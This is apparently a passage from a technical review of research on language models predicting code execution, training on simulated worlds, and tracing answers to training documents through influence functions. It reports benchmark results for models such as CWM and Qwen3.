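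The line-by-line model's errors can't be independent. On a program that simulates a four-bit counter, it once made 14,055 correct predictions in a row, which would be practically impossible with independent errors at a rate of 3.7%. The model must make errors much more often on some operations than on others. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that most of the CRUXEval errors came from picking characters out of strings and from basic string functions.

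*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that Meta's CWM has the same weakness with strings. When the model wrote traces for CRUXEval, it got 85.0% of the outputs right. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

To find out why, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. CWM got all 70 programs right when they nested five functions that worked on data other than strings. For strings, Rahmani kept only functions that CWM handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors at each step were independent, CWM would get five nested string functions right 79% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 75% with two functions and 25% with five.

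Rahmani blames tokenization, the way software splits text into chunks called tokens. The characters `-.` form a single token when they appear alone, but that token doesn't occur in the string `a-.-.b`, because the characters combine differently with their neighbours. If the program splits the string at `-.`, no token in the string matches the separator. This explanation fits the results well, but nested functions can also produce longer and stranger strings, which might be harder for other reasons. A stricter test would train the same model on individual characters.

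Rahmani allowed 8,000 tokens per trace. Running out of tokens accounted for almost half of the failures on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but few of those on CRUXEval.

A last experiment used long programs that only shuffle the values of five variables, with lines like `a, b, c = b, c, a`. CWM's accuracy collapsed after 64 lines. In most failures, the model had updated the variables correctly but then miscopied the next line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, CWM still had the right values after 128 lines in 90% of cases, which implies an error rate of about 0.08% per line.

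Rahmani concludes that the model's knowledge of what each command does is not the main problem. That seems right for these programs, although the state of a computation includes its place in the program, so a model that loses its place has also made an error about execution. Predicting an environment is more like the experiment with supplied lines, because an agent chooses each action and the model only has to predict the result. But CWM's traces also give the full state after every step, while in many environments the agent sees only part of the state.

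### Whether execution prediction improves code

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested whether learning to predict what code does helps a model write better code. They added execution traces to a mixture of ordinary coding examples and concluded that the traces gave little improvement. The share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 56.7% to 58.5% with the best trace format, about three more problems out of 164, but fell to 53.7% with another format. Rahmani lists other studies of trace training with mixed or negative results.

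Models can also be good at writing code but poor at tracing its execution. In *CoCoNUT Structural Code Understanding does not fall out of a tree*, the best of seven earlier models could fully trace only 47% of solutions to HumanEval, although these models were good at writing such solutions. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* compared 16 models, also from earlier generations, and found that they barely used reasoning about execution when finding or repairing bugs.

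In the most direct test, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, 2026) trained CWM both to solve contest problems and to predict the output of solutions. The model then wrote a solution, predicted its output on the problem's example inputs, and compared its predictions with the expected outputs. It could revise the solution up to nine times. The table gives results on 282 problems.

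| Training and procedure | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Solving only, one attempt | 60.8% |
| Solving and prediction, first attempt | 57.8% |
| Solving and prediction, after checks by prediction | 63.2% |
| Solving and prediction, after checks by running the code | 65.3% |

Training the model to predict execution did not improve its first attempts, which were slightly worse than those of the model trained only to solve problems. The benefit came from checking those attempts. Extra attempts alone don't explain it, because the same procedure made models without the new training worse, with Meta's released version of CWM losing 4.8 points and Qwen3-32B losing 10.6. Maimon and colleagues found that these models predicted outputs badly and did not use the feedback.

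*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 traces of bugs in C programs. This training, combined with step-by-step reasoning, improved the model's detection of programs that violate a stated property by more than 17 points.

None of these tests involved reward functions or simulators. Eguchi and Akiba argue in *Making LLMs Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought* that language models need to predict the outcome of code to audit their own reward functions and debug models of an environment. In reward functions, this ability would help them find only some of the known faults. For example, the penalty GPT-4 wrote for spinning an object too fast shrinks as the object speeds up, and a model could discover this by working out the penalty at two speeds. Predicting the code's output would not reveal the fault in a bonus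 for every step the agent holds the key, because that fault depends on how an agent will behave.

Systems such as WorldCoder already test simulators by running them, which takes little compute and gives an exact result, whereas a predicted result would be approximate. Learning to predict results could still help a model that has to write a simulator in a single attempt, though the first attempts in Maimon and colleagues' experiment give reason to doubt this.

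### Fine-tuning on simulated worlds

A trace covers one run of one program. In controlled experiments, Schwoebel and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on examples from many small simulated worlds and tested them on worlds the models had not seen.

In the main experiment, each world is a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. The rules come from List Functions, a benchmark that people wrote for other purposes. The model receives a few inputs with their outputs and must produce the output for a new input. After training on 128 of these worlds, it gave the correct output 40% of the time in 60 new worlds. Schwoebel and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, but replaced the correct outputs with random ones. The control model scored 6%.

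The control rules out the explanation that the model only learned to answer in the right format. The original model scored zero because it wrote explanations where the test expected a bare list. Both trained models learned the format, so the remaining 34-point gap between them must come from how often their outputs were correct.

This gap doesn't prove that training taught the model to infer rules, because training on random outputs can also destroy an ability the model already had. In a related experiment on the same benchmark, a model without extra training scored 35%, and training on wrong outputs lowered this to 3%. The prompts and scoring may have differed, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. But if the original model could have scored about 35% in the right format, training on correct outputs added only a few points, and most of the gap comes from damage done by the wrong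 outputs. A control that teaches the format without teaching any false rules would settle this.

A second experiment used simulated medical specialties, each with its own links between diseases and symptoms. The prompt listed these links, and the model had to name the disease. After training on 60 specialties, a model with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 37% to 66% on 20 new ones. A model with 32 billion parameters improved from 78% to 81%, a gain that could be due to chance.

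Part of the difference arises because even an ideal reasoner with the rules would score only 86%. Training closed 59% of the gap between the small model's score and 86%, and 38% of the large model's gap. Before training, the small model scored close to the 34% it would get by guessing from how common each disease is, so it had hardly used the stated rules. It mostly learned to apply rules from the prompt, which the large model could already do. In this respect the experiment is closer to rule translation than to rule inference.

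Correct labels mattered here too. In a harder set of specialties, Schwoebel and colleagues replaced a growing share of the diagnoses in the training data with plausible wrong ones. Accuracy fell steadily from 35% to 19%. A simulator that runs without errors but has a wrong rule could do similar harm if its rollouts became training data.

The benefit was also narrow. Training on some of the algorithms in a benchmark of classic computer science problems did not help with the other algorithms, though the model did so badly on those that the test could hardly have shown a gain. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 164 programming tasks, each with its own tests. On HumanEval, the share of its first answers that were correct fell from 78% to 70%, while the chance that at least one of five answers was correct rose from 87% to 91%.

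The list worlds and the diagnoses show how data affects learning about rules in general. They are only indirect evidence about environments like DoorKey, because neither involves a sequence of actions that change a state.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Instead of changing the training data, researchers can estimate which documents in it contributed to a particular answer. The direct way would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. Since that is far too expensive, they use an approximation called an influence function:

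influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the training loss on document x, which determines how learning from x changes the parameters θ. H describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, and f is the log-probability of the answer. A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed documents at random.

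The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical problems almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these problems often explained a method, such as how to calculate the slope of a line, or contained code for it. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers.

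The models therefore seem to have drawn on procedures more than on stored solutions. The 5 million documents are only a small sample of the training data, so the rest may contain worked solutions that the study missed. But the study did find answers to the factual questions in the same sample.

Code was also overrepresented among the documents that most influenced mathematical reasoning, both those that made the correct reasoning more likely and those that made it less likely. So source code, even without traces, can affect more than a model's ability to write similar programs.

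The results are from 2024 and concern school mathematics. The method is hard to extend because ranking a full set of training data for a single question would take about as much compute as training the model did. Applying it to a reward function for the Ant could at least show whether the influential documents are other Ant rewards or more general material on reward design and mechanics.

Even a clear result would not show what kind of procedure the model had learned. The slope formula is valid for any two points, and rewarding an agent for getting closer to its goal is a similarly general procedure. A model could apply that reward to a grid that was not in its training data without accounting for walls in the agent's way.
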